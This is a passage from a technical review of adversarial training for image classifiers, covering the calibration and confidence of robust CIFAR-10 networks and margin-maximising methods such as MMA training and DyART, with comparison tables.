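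Hard labels encourage this because they assign the true class a probability of 1 at every point in the ball, so the loss keeps falling as the logit margin grows. With softer targets, the loss is lowest at a finite margin. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a network to reproduce another network's probabilities, and derives that the best gap between two logits is then the logarithm of the ratio of their target probabilities. For targets of 0.9 and 0.05, the best gap is ln 18, or 2.89, and a larger gap does not reduce the loss further. In adversarial training with hard labels, then, perturbed images that the network cannot classify reliably lower its confidence, as in the Gaussian example, while perturbed training images that it has memorised raise it.

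### Output probabilities of deep networks

Adversarial training seems to lower the confidence of deep networks in most cases. Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 robust models from RobustBench and trained an ordinary counterpart of each architecture, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were generally less confident than the ordinary ones in both their right and wrong predictions, even on unaltered images. Under PGD, the ordinary models were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Square Attack hardly affected the mean confidence of the robust models but made that of the ordinary models fluctuate heavily.

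The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because some of the robust models had additional training data and none of their counterparts did. Architecture also affects confidence. Two of the CIFAR-10 designs had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. One normalises the features and weights that produce the logits, which directly restricts the size of the logits, and the other combines three networks. A robust model's low confidence can therefore come mainly from its design rather than from the perturbations it was trained on.

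Wu and colleagues looked at the whole set of output probabilities instead of the largest one. They plotted the entropy of the outputs of two 18-layer networks, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially with ten-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With ten classes, it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all ten are equally likely.

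On CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary network's predictions had low entropy when they were right and anywhere from low to high entropy when they were wrong. The robust network's wrong predictions tended to have high entropy. Most CIFAR-100 images belong to classes that don't occur in CIFAR-10, so neither network could classify them correctly. On images from CIFAR-100, the ordinary network was still confident, while the robust one spread its probabilities widely.

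Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that robust models are well calibrated. The entropy plots can't support that, because a network with high entropy on every input will also have high entropy on its errors and on unfamiliar images. The robust network did have high entropy on average on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, most of which it classifies correctly. This fits underconfidence at least as well as good calibration, and Croce and colleagues found that most robust l-infinity models are underconfident.

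Croce and colleagues also tested how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using CIFAR-100 and two other image sets as the unfamiliar images. Separation depends on how the images rank by confidence, not on the overall level of confidence. Robust l-infinity models did worse than the ordinary model. So the high entropy that Wu and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100 images is not evidence that adversarial training makes a network better at detecting unfamiliar images.

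They also measured how far the output probabilities for each test image moved under a ten-step PGD attack, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The ordinary network's outputs changed drastically, while the robust network's changed little, even when the attack changed the predicted class. The Gaussian example shows the same pattern, where moving the input by 0.5 changes the logit by 1.5 in the ordinary model and by 1 in the robust one. An output that has to stay nearly constant across the ball cannot go from very confident in one class to very confident in another over a short distance, so images near the boundary must have moderate probabilities.

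An attacker may also want to change the confidence itself. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) tested attacks designed to lower or raise the entropy of the output on 15 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and eight robust ImageNet classifiers. It describes the models as naturally resistant to attacks that try to make them overconfident, and attributes this to their "under-confident nature". The attacks designed to raise entropy had uneven effects. In several of the CIFAR-10 models, the entropies after the attack clustered around 0.1 and 1.6. An entropy of 0.1 corresponds roughly to a prediction of 98% for one class and 2% for another, and 1.6 to about five equally likely classes. Some images therefore kept a very confident prediction under an attack meant to make it uncertain, which is unexpected if robust models are generally underconfident.

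Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) remark in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* that calibration research has rarely dealt with underconfidence. They construct perturbations that expose it and add the perturbed images to the training data alongside ordinary adversarial examples.

Low confidence matters less if the user never reads the probabilities. In conformal prediction, the classifier returns a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The simplest version takes the probabilities the network gives to the true class on held-out labelled examples, finds the threshold that about 90% of them exceed, and returns every class above that threshold for a new input. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, report that adversarial training makes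 these sets smaller, and so more informative, when the inputs may be under attack. Their theory assumes l2 perturbations, but their experiments use single-step l-infinity attacks in both training and testing, the kind that Mądry and colleagues found too weak to train on at large radii. The result is compatible with heavy underconfidence, because the threshold comes from labelled examples and is therefore lower for a network whose probabilities are all too low.

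## Training that maximises the margin

Margin-maximising training, unlike norm-bounded training, directly tries to increase the distance from each image to the decision boundary. Deep networks have no formula for this distance, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it and how they use the estimate to update the network's parameters.

### Support vector machines and first-order methods

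Margin maximisation goes back to the support vector machine (SVM) of the 1990s. In its simplest form, an SVM separates two classes by the sign of a linear score w·x + b, and the distance from an input x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. The training data are separable if some choice of w and b classifies every example correctly. Training a hard-margin SVM on separable data means finding the choice that does this with the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example.

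Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, carried this over to deep networks by treating the logits as linear around each input. The estimated distance to the boundary between the true class y and another class j is then

[ z(y) − z(j) ] / ‖ ∇z(y) − ∇z(j) ‖

The gradients are with respect to the input x. The norm in the denominator is the l1 norm for l-infinity perturbations and the l2 norm for l2 perturbations. In the l2 case, the formula gives Liu and Chan's effective margin. The training loss is how far the estimate falls short of a target γ, or zero if it doesn't. For a misclassified example the estimate is negative, so the loss is γ plus the estimated distance back to the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues also applied the loss to hidden layers, measuring the distance in the space of a layer's outputs.

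A linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary can be far off. Suppose the input is a single number and moving it by t changes the logit margin to 6 − t − t². At t = 0 the logit margin is 6 and falls by 1 per unit, so the estimated distance is 6. But the logit margin falls faster as t grows, and it reaches zero at t = 2.

Differentiating the estimate with respect to the parameters requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Elsayed and colleagues therefore treated the denominator as a constant in each update and recomputed it for the next one. This made little difference to accuracy on MNIST, but it can affect confidence. With a constant denominator, the update only increases the gap between the logits. Scaling up all the logits can do this, which raises confidence without increasing the estimated distance.

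In tests that predate AutoAttack, the method's largest gains over the baseline methods under attack were 11% for ImageNet, 14% for CIFAR-10 and 21% for MNIST. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 with this loss, applied only to the input, and with several modified versions. Under the cross-entropy PGD attack that AutoAttack runs first, the original loss reached a robust accuracy of 14.3% and the best modified version reached 49.3%. Under the full AutoAttack, these fell to 0% and 0.13%. Very large logits could cause such a drop because they can leave the cross-entropy attack with almost no gradient to follow, but Brooks and colleagues did not report logit sizes.

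### The MMA objective

Ding and colleagues start from the true distance d(x), the input margin, and divide the training examples into those the network currently classifies correctly and those it doesn't:

min over θ of Σ max( 0, d_max − d(x) ) + b · Σ L(x, y)

The first sum runs over the correctly classified examples and the second over the misclassified ones. L is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy, and b is a weight. A correctly classified example adds d_max minus its margin to the objective, and adds nothing once its margin reaches the cap d_max. A misclassified example has a margin of zero, and small changes to the parameters normally leave it at zero, so the margin provides no gradient to train on. Training therefore uses L for that example until the network classifies it correctly.

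An SVM maximises the smallest margin in the training set, while MMA training maximises the average margin, counting each margin only up to the cap, d_max. Suppose one boundary gives three examples margins of 1, 1 and 1, and another gives them margins of 0.5, 2 and 2. An SVM would choose the first because its smallest margin is larger. With a d_max of 2, the margins fall short of the cap by a total of 3 for the first boundary and 1.5 for the second, so MMA training would choose the second. With a d_max of 1, the totals are 0 and 0.5, so it would choose the first.

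*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) presents evidence that ordinary training of deep networks increases the smallest margin but reduces the average one, and that a penalty designed to raise the average makes networks more robust. Mickisch and colleagues also observed the average distance falling during training.

### Why lowering the loss at the boundary enlarges the margin

Increasing d(x) by gradient descent requires knowing how it changes with the network's parameters. Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem for the min-max objective, where the set of allowed perturbations is fixed, like a ball of radius ε. The theorem doesn't apply to the input margin, which is a minimum over the perturbations that cause an error, because that set changes with every parameter update.

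Ding and colleagues avoided this problem. Let δ* be the shortest perturbation that takes x to the boundary, where the logit margin is zero. If an update raises the logit margin at x + δ*, that point is now on the correct side of the boundary, so the boundary has moved away from x in that direction. They state in Theorem 2.1 that gradient descent on the negative logit margin at x + δ*, with a suitable step size, increases d(x).

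In the example with the logit margin 6 − t − t², the boundary point is at t = 2, where the logit margin falls by 5 per unit. An update that raises the logit margin by 0.1 there moves the boundary outwards by about 0.1 / 5 = 0.02. At the original input, t = 0, the logit margin falls by 1 per unit, so using that slope would predict a shift of 0.1.

For smooth functions, Proposition 2.1 gives the exact rate of change. In the l2 norm and written with the logit margin m, it is

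∇d(x) = ∇m(x + δ*) / ‖ ∇ₓm(x + δ*) ‖

The gradients without a subscript are with respect to the parameters, and the one in the denominator is with respect to the input. Ding and colleagues print the formula with the negative logit margin but omit the minus sign this requires, though their remark directly after it has the direction right. The proposition assumes that δ* is unique and that the loss and the norm are twice differentiable near it. Networks with piecewise linear units and the l-infinity norm violate the smoothness condition. For such networks, Proposition 2.2 makes the weaker claim that some direction in parameter space lowers the loss at δ*, and that lowering this loss enlarges the margin.

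Both results concern a single example whose nearest boundary point is known exactly. In practice, each training update averages over a batch of examples, and a change that moves the boundary away from one example can move it closer to another.

### The soft logit margin

The logit margin depends on only two logits, and its gradient jumps whenever a different class becomes the runner-up. Ding and colleagues found this unstable in training and replaced the maximum over the other classes with a smooth function of all their logits:

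m_soft(x) = z(y) − ln Σ exp( z(j) ), with the sum running over all classes j other than y

The soft logit margin is zero exactly where the softmax gives the true class a probability of one half. The true class can still have the largest logit there, because several other classes can split the remaining probability. The soft boundary therefore lies either on the image's side of the decision boundary or on the decision boundary itself, and the distance to it is a lower bound on the input margin. With ten classes, the ordinary logit margin on the soft boundary ranges from 0, when one other class has nearly all the remaining probability, to ln 9 (about 2.2), when all nine share it equally.

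Unlike the decision boundary, the soft boundary depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant greater than 1 shrinks the combined advantage of the rival classes relative to the gaps between classes, which moves the soft boundary towards the decision boundary. A network can therefore increase its soft margin somewhat by producing larger logits, without becoming more robust.

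The gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of the negative soft logit margin multiplied by 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the true class. The two gradients point in the same direction, so Ding and colleagues could use ordinary cross-entropy at the boundary point. The factor is one half for every example on the soft boundary. However, this loss omits the division by the slope in Proposition 2.1, so examples near a steep part of the boundary get more weight than they do in the true gradient of the average margin.

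### The search and the training step

Finding δ* exactly is intractable for a deep network. The search that Ding and colleagues use instead, Adaptive Norm PGD, combines PGD with bisection. One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images and separate the correctly classified ones from the misclassified ones.
2. For each correctly classified image, look up the margin found for it in the previous pass through the data, and run ten-step PGD within that radius. The first pass uses a preset radius.
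3. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and search along it for the point where the soft logit margin is zero. If PGD has changed the prediction, the point lies between the image and the perturbed image. Otherwise, search farther out, up to 1.05 times d_max. Ten bisections narrow the interval about a thousandfold.
4. Store the distance to this point as the image's new margin. If it is below d_max, add the perturbed image to the training batch.
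5. Add up the cross-entropy losses, with a weight of 1 for each misclassified image, 1/3 for each correctly classified image in its unaltered form and 2/3 for each perturbed image.
6. Change the parameters to lower this sum.

The point found in step 3 is on the soft boundary, but a nearer boundary point may exist in another direction. The estimated distance is therefore too large whenever PGD finds a poor direction.

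The weights in step 5 come from a term added to the original objective. When Ding and colleagues trained only on misclassified images and boundary points, the loss changed very little around each image, which made it hard for PGD to find good directions. They therefore added the cross-entropy on all unaltered images, giving it a weight of 1/3 and the original loss a weight of 2/3. They chose these weights after also trying equal weights and the reverse split. A misclassified image appears in both terms, so its total weight is 1.

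The flat surface also made these networks look more robust than they were. A network trained with a d_max of 32/255 and no added clean loss had a robust accuracy of 53.7% at a radius of 8/255 under PGD attacks on the network itself. Perturbations computed on other networks brought this down to 46.3%. With the clean loss, the figures were 50.2% and 47.2%. Although the clean loss is computed on unaltered images, adding it lowered accuracy on such images from 86.1% to 84.4% and raised average robust accuracy over eight radii from 21.1% to 22.5%. Ding and colleagues attribute this result to better perturbations during training, which shift the emphasis towards robustness.

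### What a fixed radius does to the margin

MMA training is close to norm-bounded training with a separate radius for each image. Ding and colleagues use this relation in their Theorem 3.1 to work out how an update at a fixed ε affects the input margin.

Let ℓ be the lowest logit margin anywhere in the ball of radius ε around an image, and suppose an update raises this minimum. Before the update, the nearest point with a logit margin of ℓ was at most ε away. Afterwards, no point in the ball has a logit margin that low, so the nearest such point is farther out. How this distance relates to the input margin depends on ε:

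- If ε equals the input margin, ℓ is zero and the distance is the input margin itself, which therefore grows.
- If ε is smaller than the input margin, ℓ is positive. The logit margin falls to ℓ before it falls to zero, so the distance is a lower bound on the input margin.
- If ε is larger than the input margin, ℓ is negative. The logit margin falls to zero before it falls to ℓ, so the distance is only an upper bound.

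Raising the lower bound keeps the input margin above ε but doesn't necessarily increase it. Raising the upper bound guarantees nothing about the input margin. Suppose an image has an input margin of 1, ε is 2, and the logit margin falls steadily from 1 at the image to −1 at distance 2. An update might raise the logit margin at distance 2 to −0.5 while moving the zero crossing from 1 to 0.8. This lowers the worst loss in the ball but makes the image easier to attack.

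The theorem assumes the loss is the negative logit margin. For cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues argue the result holds approximately when ε is at most the soft margin, because the gradients point the same way.

The theorem suggests that training with a large ε should work better if the radius starts small, since fewer images then have margins below it. On CIFAR-10, norm-bounded training at 24/255 reached only 10.9% clean accuracy, barely better than guessing. Growing the radius linearly from zero over the first 50 passes through the data raised clean accuracy to 58.4%, with 41.1% accuracy at 8/255. This result supports the theorem but doesn't confirm its explanation, because an easier start could help for other reasons. On MNIST, where training at a constant l-infinity radius of 0.45 failed completely, training with a growing radius did slightly better than MMA training, so separate radii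 brought no extra benefit there.

The following table shows where each method lowers the loss, assuming that d_max is larger than ε, as it usually is:

| Image | Norm-bounded training | MMA training |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | worst point found within ε | unaltered image |
| Margin below ε | worst point found within ε, already past the boundary | nearest boundary point found, and unaltered image |
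| Margin between ε and d_max | worst point found within ε, still classified correctly | nearest boundary point found, farther away than ε, and unaltered image |
| Margin above d_max | worst point found within ε | unaltered image only |

For an image whose margin is exactly ε, the two methods are the same except for the added clean loss. For an image with a larger margin, norm-bounded training keeps raising the logit margin at distance ε, which ties the size of the logits to a fixed distance in pixel space. MMA training positions the boundary, where the leading logits are close together, and separately raises the probability of the correct class at the image itself. Its loss does not fix how steeply the logits rise between the boundary and the image. This may be why Ngnawé and colleagues found that logit margins rank images so poorly by distance to the boundary in the l-infinity MMA model,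 though the ranking is much better in the l2 model, which suggests that this is not the full explanation.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks. In the table, PGD-8 stands for norm-bounded training with a radius of 8/255, and MMA-12 for MMA training with a d_max of 12/255. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all 320 PGD attacks, most of them computed on other networks. The last column gives the average robust accuracy over eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255.

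| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 20.0% |
| PGD-16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% | 23.2% |
| PGD-24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| MMA-12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 19.2% |
| MMA-20 | 86.6% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 16.6% | 3.3% | 21.7% |
| MMA-32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 22.5% |
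| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 23.7% |

At 8/255, MMA training has no clear advantage over PGD-8. A second MMA-32 network, trained from a different random start, reached 46.0%, so MMA-32 and PGD-8 differ by less than the two MMA-32 runs do. At 16/255, MMA-32 did better than PGD-8 in this test. Both MMA-32 networks stayed above 18%, compared with 12.3% for PGD-8 at a similar clean accuracy. TRADES beat MMA-32 at every radius up to 12/255, but Ding and colleagues had downloaded the TRADES model instead of training it under the same conditions, so its lead may partly reflect a different network.

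The clearest benefit is that the cap needs little tuning. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by about four points, whereas doubling the radius of norm-bounded training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by 16 points, and training fails at 24/255. With a d_max of 32/255, most images never reach the cap, and the objective doesn't trade away clean accuracy to get them there.

Ding and colleagues also tracked the margins of 500 training images in two l2 networks, PGD-2.5 and MMA-3.0. By the end of training, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05 in the PGD-2.5 network and 20.4% in the MMA-3.0 network. In the PGD-2.5 network, many images stayed near the boundary throughout training while others moved more than 2.5 away from it. Ding and colleagues interpret this as the effect their theorem allows for, in which training at a fixed radius neglects images whose margins are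 smaller than that radius.

A simpler factor accounts for much of the difference. A misclassified image has a margin of zero, and the two networks misclassified 34.8% and 18.8% of the test images in a separate measurement, close to the shares of training images with tiny margins. PGD-2.5 was also the norm-bounded l2 network with the largest radius. The following table gives the shortest successful l2 perturbation that an attack by Carlini and Wagner found for each of 1,000 test images:

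| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-0.5 | 89.2% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| MMA-1.0 | 88.4% | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| PGD-1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| MMA-2.0 | 84.2% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| PGD-1.5 | 76.0% | 1.11 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| MMA-3.0 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| PGD-2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

PGD-2.5, a norm-bounded network, has the largest average margin, even though MMA training is designed to maximise that average. However, PGD-2.5's clean accuracy is 16 points lower than MMA-3.0's. Where the two methods have similar clean accuracy, as with PGD-1.0 and MMA-2.0, their margins are almost the same. MMA training therefore reaches roughly the same trade-off between accuracy and margin as norm-bounded training with a well-chosen ε, and is clearly better only than norm-bounded training with a large ε.

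The paper reports accuracies and distances but not confidence or calibration. Later researchers tested networks that Ding and colleagues had released and found that an MMA model was overconfident.

### DyART

Xu and colleagues measured how a training update changes individual margins by computing the speed at which the decision boundary moves relative to each image. This speed is the rate at which the update raises the logit margin at the nearest boundary point, divided by the slope of the logit margin there. They applied one update of norm-bounded adversarial training, with a bound of 8/255, to each of two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and one with a robust accuracy of 42%. The boundary moved towards 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though these images were in the batch used for the update.

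Their method, DyART, is meant to reduce this conflict by giving small margins priority. A correctly classified image with margin R contributes

h(R) = exp(−αR) / α if R is below a cut-off r₀, and zero otherwise

and the total, with a weight λ, is added to the ordinary cross-entropy on unaltered images. The curve is steepest at R = 0, so an increase in a small margin lowers the loss more than an equal increase in a large one. The priority is mild at the published settings for CIFAR-10, where α is 3 and r₀ is 16/255. The slope of h shrinks only from 1 at the boundary to exp(−0.19), or 0.83, at the cut-off. In the MMA objective it is 1 for every margin below d_max.

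How the gradient is treated may matter more. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for the gradient of the margin that also covers the l-infinity norm, and they keep the division by the slope at the boundary point, which MMA training leaves out. Like Ding and colleagues, they measure the distance to a soft boundary, but they multiply the logits by 5 in the smoothing, which brings the soft boundary closer to the decision boundary. They find the nearest point on the soft boundary with 20 steps of a modified FAB attack. They begin with ten passes of ordinary training because DyART needs correctly classified images to work on.

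In the single-update test, DyART reduced the share of the most vulnerable images that the boundary approached from 29.2% to 15.3%. These were images with margins below 4/255 in the network without robustness. The test didn't include MMA training. For a full comparison, Xu and colleagues trained larger networks with each method, tuned them for robustness at 8/255 and attacked them with AutoAttack:

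| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 35.7% | 20.8% |

MMA training is less robust than norm-bounded training at every radius, including 16/255, where it was more robust in the original experiments. DyART is about as robust as TRADES at 8/255, leading by less than half a point, and its clean accuracy is nearly three points higher. TRADES is more robust at 12/255 and 16/255. So a method that works on the margins can compete with norm-bounded training, but it is not generally more robust. With extra training images from a generative model, DyART reached 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 63.9% at 8/255.

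Brooks and colleagues tested which parts of DyART make it robust by adding them one at a time to the first-order loss. Only the complete method had any real robustness under AutoAttack, at 33.2%, with a clean accuracy of 72.8%. Replacing the linear estimate of the distance with the more accurate FAB search did not help. They conclude that an accurate gradient of the margin matters more than an accurate margin. That is plausible, but the full method differs from the version with FAB and a soft boundary in other ways, including the exponential cost and its weight.

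Their evidence for the exponential cost is weaker. With the same weight λ of 25, the network trained with it scored 26.8% under the cross-entropy attack, compared with 27.6% for the original cost. The score rose to 49.3% only when they also increased λ to 1,000, and they did not try that weight with the original cost. The two costs have almost the same slope and should give similar results, so the increase probably came from the weight. The larger weight did little for true robustness, since the network that scored 49.3% fell to 0.13% under AutoAttack.

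### Excessive margin

All these methods assume that larger margins are worth having. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) argues that norm-bounded adversarial training pushes the boundary farther than necessary along certain adversarial directions, which partly explains why it lowers clean accuracy. It proposes helper-based adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples with deliberately wrong labels to hold the boundary back in those directions. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) also reports better clean accuracy with no loss of robust accuracy, using what it calls helper adversarial examples, which take little computation to produce during the usual search for perturbations. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a recent attempt to reconcile clean accuracy with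 robustness, cites the work on excessive margin.

The claim conflicts less with MMA training than it seems to. Norm-bounded training can leave some images with more margin than necessary and others with hardly any. In the PGD-2.5 network, for example, some margins exceeded 2.5 while more than a third were below 0.05. The cap in the MMA objective prevents some of this excess, because an image whose margin exceeds d_max no longer contributes a boundary point. But the cap is the same for every image, while the margin an image can have without harm depends on how close it is to images of other classes. Most CIFAR-10 images can't reach a margin anywhere near a d_max of 32/255, so the cap rarely applies in such a network, and the boundary settles where the opposing effects of neighbouring images balance.

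## Measured calibration of margin-trained and norm-bounded models

The evidence that margin-trained networks are overconfident comes from Croce and colleagues. They compared the confidence of robust networks from the RobustBench library with their accuracy on unaltered test images, and found them worse calibrated than an ordinary network. The library then held 39 l-infinity models and 17 l2 models for CIFAR-10. Grabinski and colleagues later paired networks from the same library with ordinary counterparts and reported that the robust ones were better calibrated, but their figure for the ordinary networks can't be a standard expected calibration error (ECE).

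### The l-infinity models

Croce and colleagues computed each network's ECE with 15 equal-width bins. To find the best temperature, they tried every multiple of 0.001 up to 1 and the reciprocal of each, which covers temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000. No network's best temperature was at either end of this range. They don't mention using separate images to choose the temperature, so the ECE after scaling may be too low, but only slightly, because fitting a single parameter to thousands of images can't cause much overfitting.

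Before temperature scaling, the ordinary network had an ECE of about 4%, while the robust networks averaged 21%. The best temperature was below 1 for most of the robust networks, which means they were underconfident. The ordinary network and the MMA network of Ding and colleagues were the only overconfident networks in the comparison. Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE gap between the robust networks and the ordinary one.

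An average ECE of 21% already suggests that networks this accurate are underconfident. Mean confidence in a bin can't exceed 1, so in an overconfident bin the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the bin's error rate. Overconfident bins can therefore contribute no more to the ECE than the network's overall error rate. The 49 robust CIFAR-10 networks that Grabinski and colleagues took from the same library have an average accuracy of 86.9%, or an error rate of 13.1%. If the networks behind the 21% are about as accurate, at least 7.9 of those 21 points must come from underconfident bins.

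The same limit applies to the MMA network, which classifies 84.36% of the test images correctly. If its confidence is too high in every bin, its ECE is at most 15.6%, well below the average for the robust networks. It could therefore be overconfident and still better calibrated than most of them. Croce and colleagues describe the direction of its error in their text but do not give its ECE or best temperature there, so the size of the overconfidence remains unclear.

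The network by Pang and colleagues, which normalises features and weights, has the highest ECE, at 70%. Grabinski and colleagues list its accuracy as 85.14%. At that accuracy, overconfident bins can account for at most 15 points of the ECE. At least 55 points must therefore come from underconfident bins, so the mean confidence is at most 0.45. The network's design could be enough to cause this low confidence. If each logit is a cosine between −1 and 1, and the network doesn't multiply it by a constant, the confidence over ten classes can't exceed 0.45. If the 21% average covers all 39 networks, leaving this one out lowers it by only 1.3 points.

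### The l2 models

The l2 results have the same pattern. Most of the robust networks were underconfident. Apart from the ordinary network, only the l2 version of MMA and a network by Rony and colleagues (2019) were overconfident. Rony and colleagues trained on perturbations from their Decoupling Direction and Norm attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that causes an error. Croce and colleagues classify both methods as maximising the margin instead of training on norm-bounded perturbations. The finding is therefore based on three networks, although people often cite it for the l-infinity MMA network alone.

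Norm-bounded l2 networks can be well calibrated without any correction. One by Engstrom and colleagues had an ECE of 1.41%, compared with 3.71% for the ordinary network, but most of the other l2 networks were still underconfident. The size of the perturbations may explain why an l2 network could be well calibrated. In the Gaussian example, underconfidence grows with the training radius, and the standard l2 radius of 0.5 seems to make an easier task than an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The best l2 network in the library reached 95.74% accuracy on clean images and 82.32% under AutoAttack, while the best l-infinity network reached 92.23% and 66.58%.

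After temperature scaling, a different norm-bounded network, by Gowal and colleagues, had the lowest ECE, at 1.00% compared with 1.11% for the ordinary network. This difference is too small to matter, because with 10,000 test images, random variation in each bin's accuracy would give even a perfectly calibrated network an ECE of roughly half a percent.

### What else could explain the overconfidence

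The three overconfident margin-trained networks come from two research groups and cover two norms, so a single faulty network can't explain the pattern. Coincidence is also unlikely. One plot by Croce and colleagues shows 13 robust l2 models. If two of them were overconfident for reasons unrelated to their training objective, the chance that they would be exactly the two margin-trained ones is 1 in 78. The evidence against coincidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because Croce and colleagues noticed what the overconfident networks had in common only after measuring them. The two MMA networks also share a training recipe, so they aren't independent cases.

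The l-infinity MMA network is the only one of the 49 with its architecture, which could also affect its calibration. It is a WideResNet-28-4, a residual network with 28 layers and a width factor of 4. Many of the others have a width factor of 10 or more. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so the MMA network has about a sixth as many as a WideResNet-28-10. Its small size is unlikely to explain its overconfidence, however. Guo and colleagues found that ordinary networks became worse calibrated as they got wider, so if this also holds for robust networks, a narrow one should be less overconfident.

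The MMA network is also the least robust of the 49, with 41.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network by Wong and colleagues is evidence that weak robustness does not always bring overconfidence, although the ordinary network has no robustness and is overconfident too. The Wong network was trained on norm-bounded perturbations from a low-compute, single-step attack, and its robust accuracy is 43.21%, less than two points above MMA's. It belongs to the library, and MMA was the only robust l-infinity network that Croce and colleagues found to be overconfident.

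The network's clean accuracy matches that of MMA-32. The training recipe is harder to rule out as the cause of the network's confidence, which could come from the margin objective, the added clean loss, the choice of perturbations or the training schedule. Croce and colleagues did not vary any of these or otherwise test the cause.

A better comparison would use networks that differ only in their training objective. PGD-8 and MMA-32 would make a suitable pair, but Croce and colleagues give no calibration results for PGD-8. The comparison would also need several training runs per method, because a single network's calibration may depend on its random initialisation. The analysis does not include DyART, which appeared later.

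### Confidence on errors

Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 pairs of robust and ordinary networks: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. Many of the robust CIFAR-10 networks share an ordinary counterpart, so the 49 pairs are not separate comparisons. Judging by the listed architectures and accuracies, there are about two dozen different ordinary networks.

Robust networks were consistently less confident on their errors than ordinary ones, which fits the general underconfidence that Croce and colleagues found. The MMA network is one of the 49 networks, but the CIFAR-10 bar charts don't label individual networks, so we can't tell how confident it is on its errors. Even if it is less confident on them than its ordinary counterpart, it can still be overconfident relative to its accuracy.

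The following table illustrates this with the real accuracies of the MMA network, its ordinary counterpart and the TRADES network. The confidences are invented.

| Network | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence on errors | Mean confidence | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.967 | +0.024 |
| MMA | 84.4% | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.886 | +0.043 |
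| TRADES | 84.9% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.662 | −0.187 |

With these numbers, the MMA network is less confident on its errors than the ordinary network but more overconfident overall, because it makes almost three times as many errors. Both findings can therefore hold for the same network.

The ordinary networks may also be unusual. Grabinski and colleagues trained those for the two CIFAR datasets with a weight decay of 0.01, but used 0.0005 for ten robust networks they trained themselves. Strong weight decay tends to keep logits small, so the ordinary networks may have been less confident than usual, which would make the difference in confidence on errors look smaller than it is. Several ordinary networks were also less accurate than their robust partners. The ordinary version of one very large network reached 87.91% accuracy, while the best robust version, which had extra training data, reached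 92.23%.

Norm-bounded training can also produce robust networks with high confidence, so such confidence does not require margin-maximising training. Grabinski and colleagues trained ten robust networks on single-step perturbations with a radius of 8/255, using a modified downsampling step between layers. These networks had high confidence in their right answers, with little variation between images, and lower confidence in their wrong ones. A robust network by Dai and colleagues, with an activation function that adapts during training, also kept high confidence in its right answers. There is no comparison of mean confidence with accuracy for these networks, so they could be overconfident, underconfident or neither.

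### An ECE of 0.67

The two studies conflict when they measure calibration itself. Croce and colleagues found a higher ECE in robust networks than in an ordinary one. Grabinski and colleagues reported a much lower ECE in robust networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives their averages, including those for CIFAR-100 from Grabinski and colleagues' workshop version of the paper:

| Test images | Ordinary networks | Robust networks |
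|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100, Square Attack | 0.28 | 0.21 |

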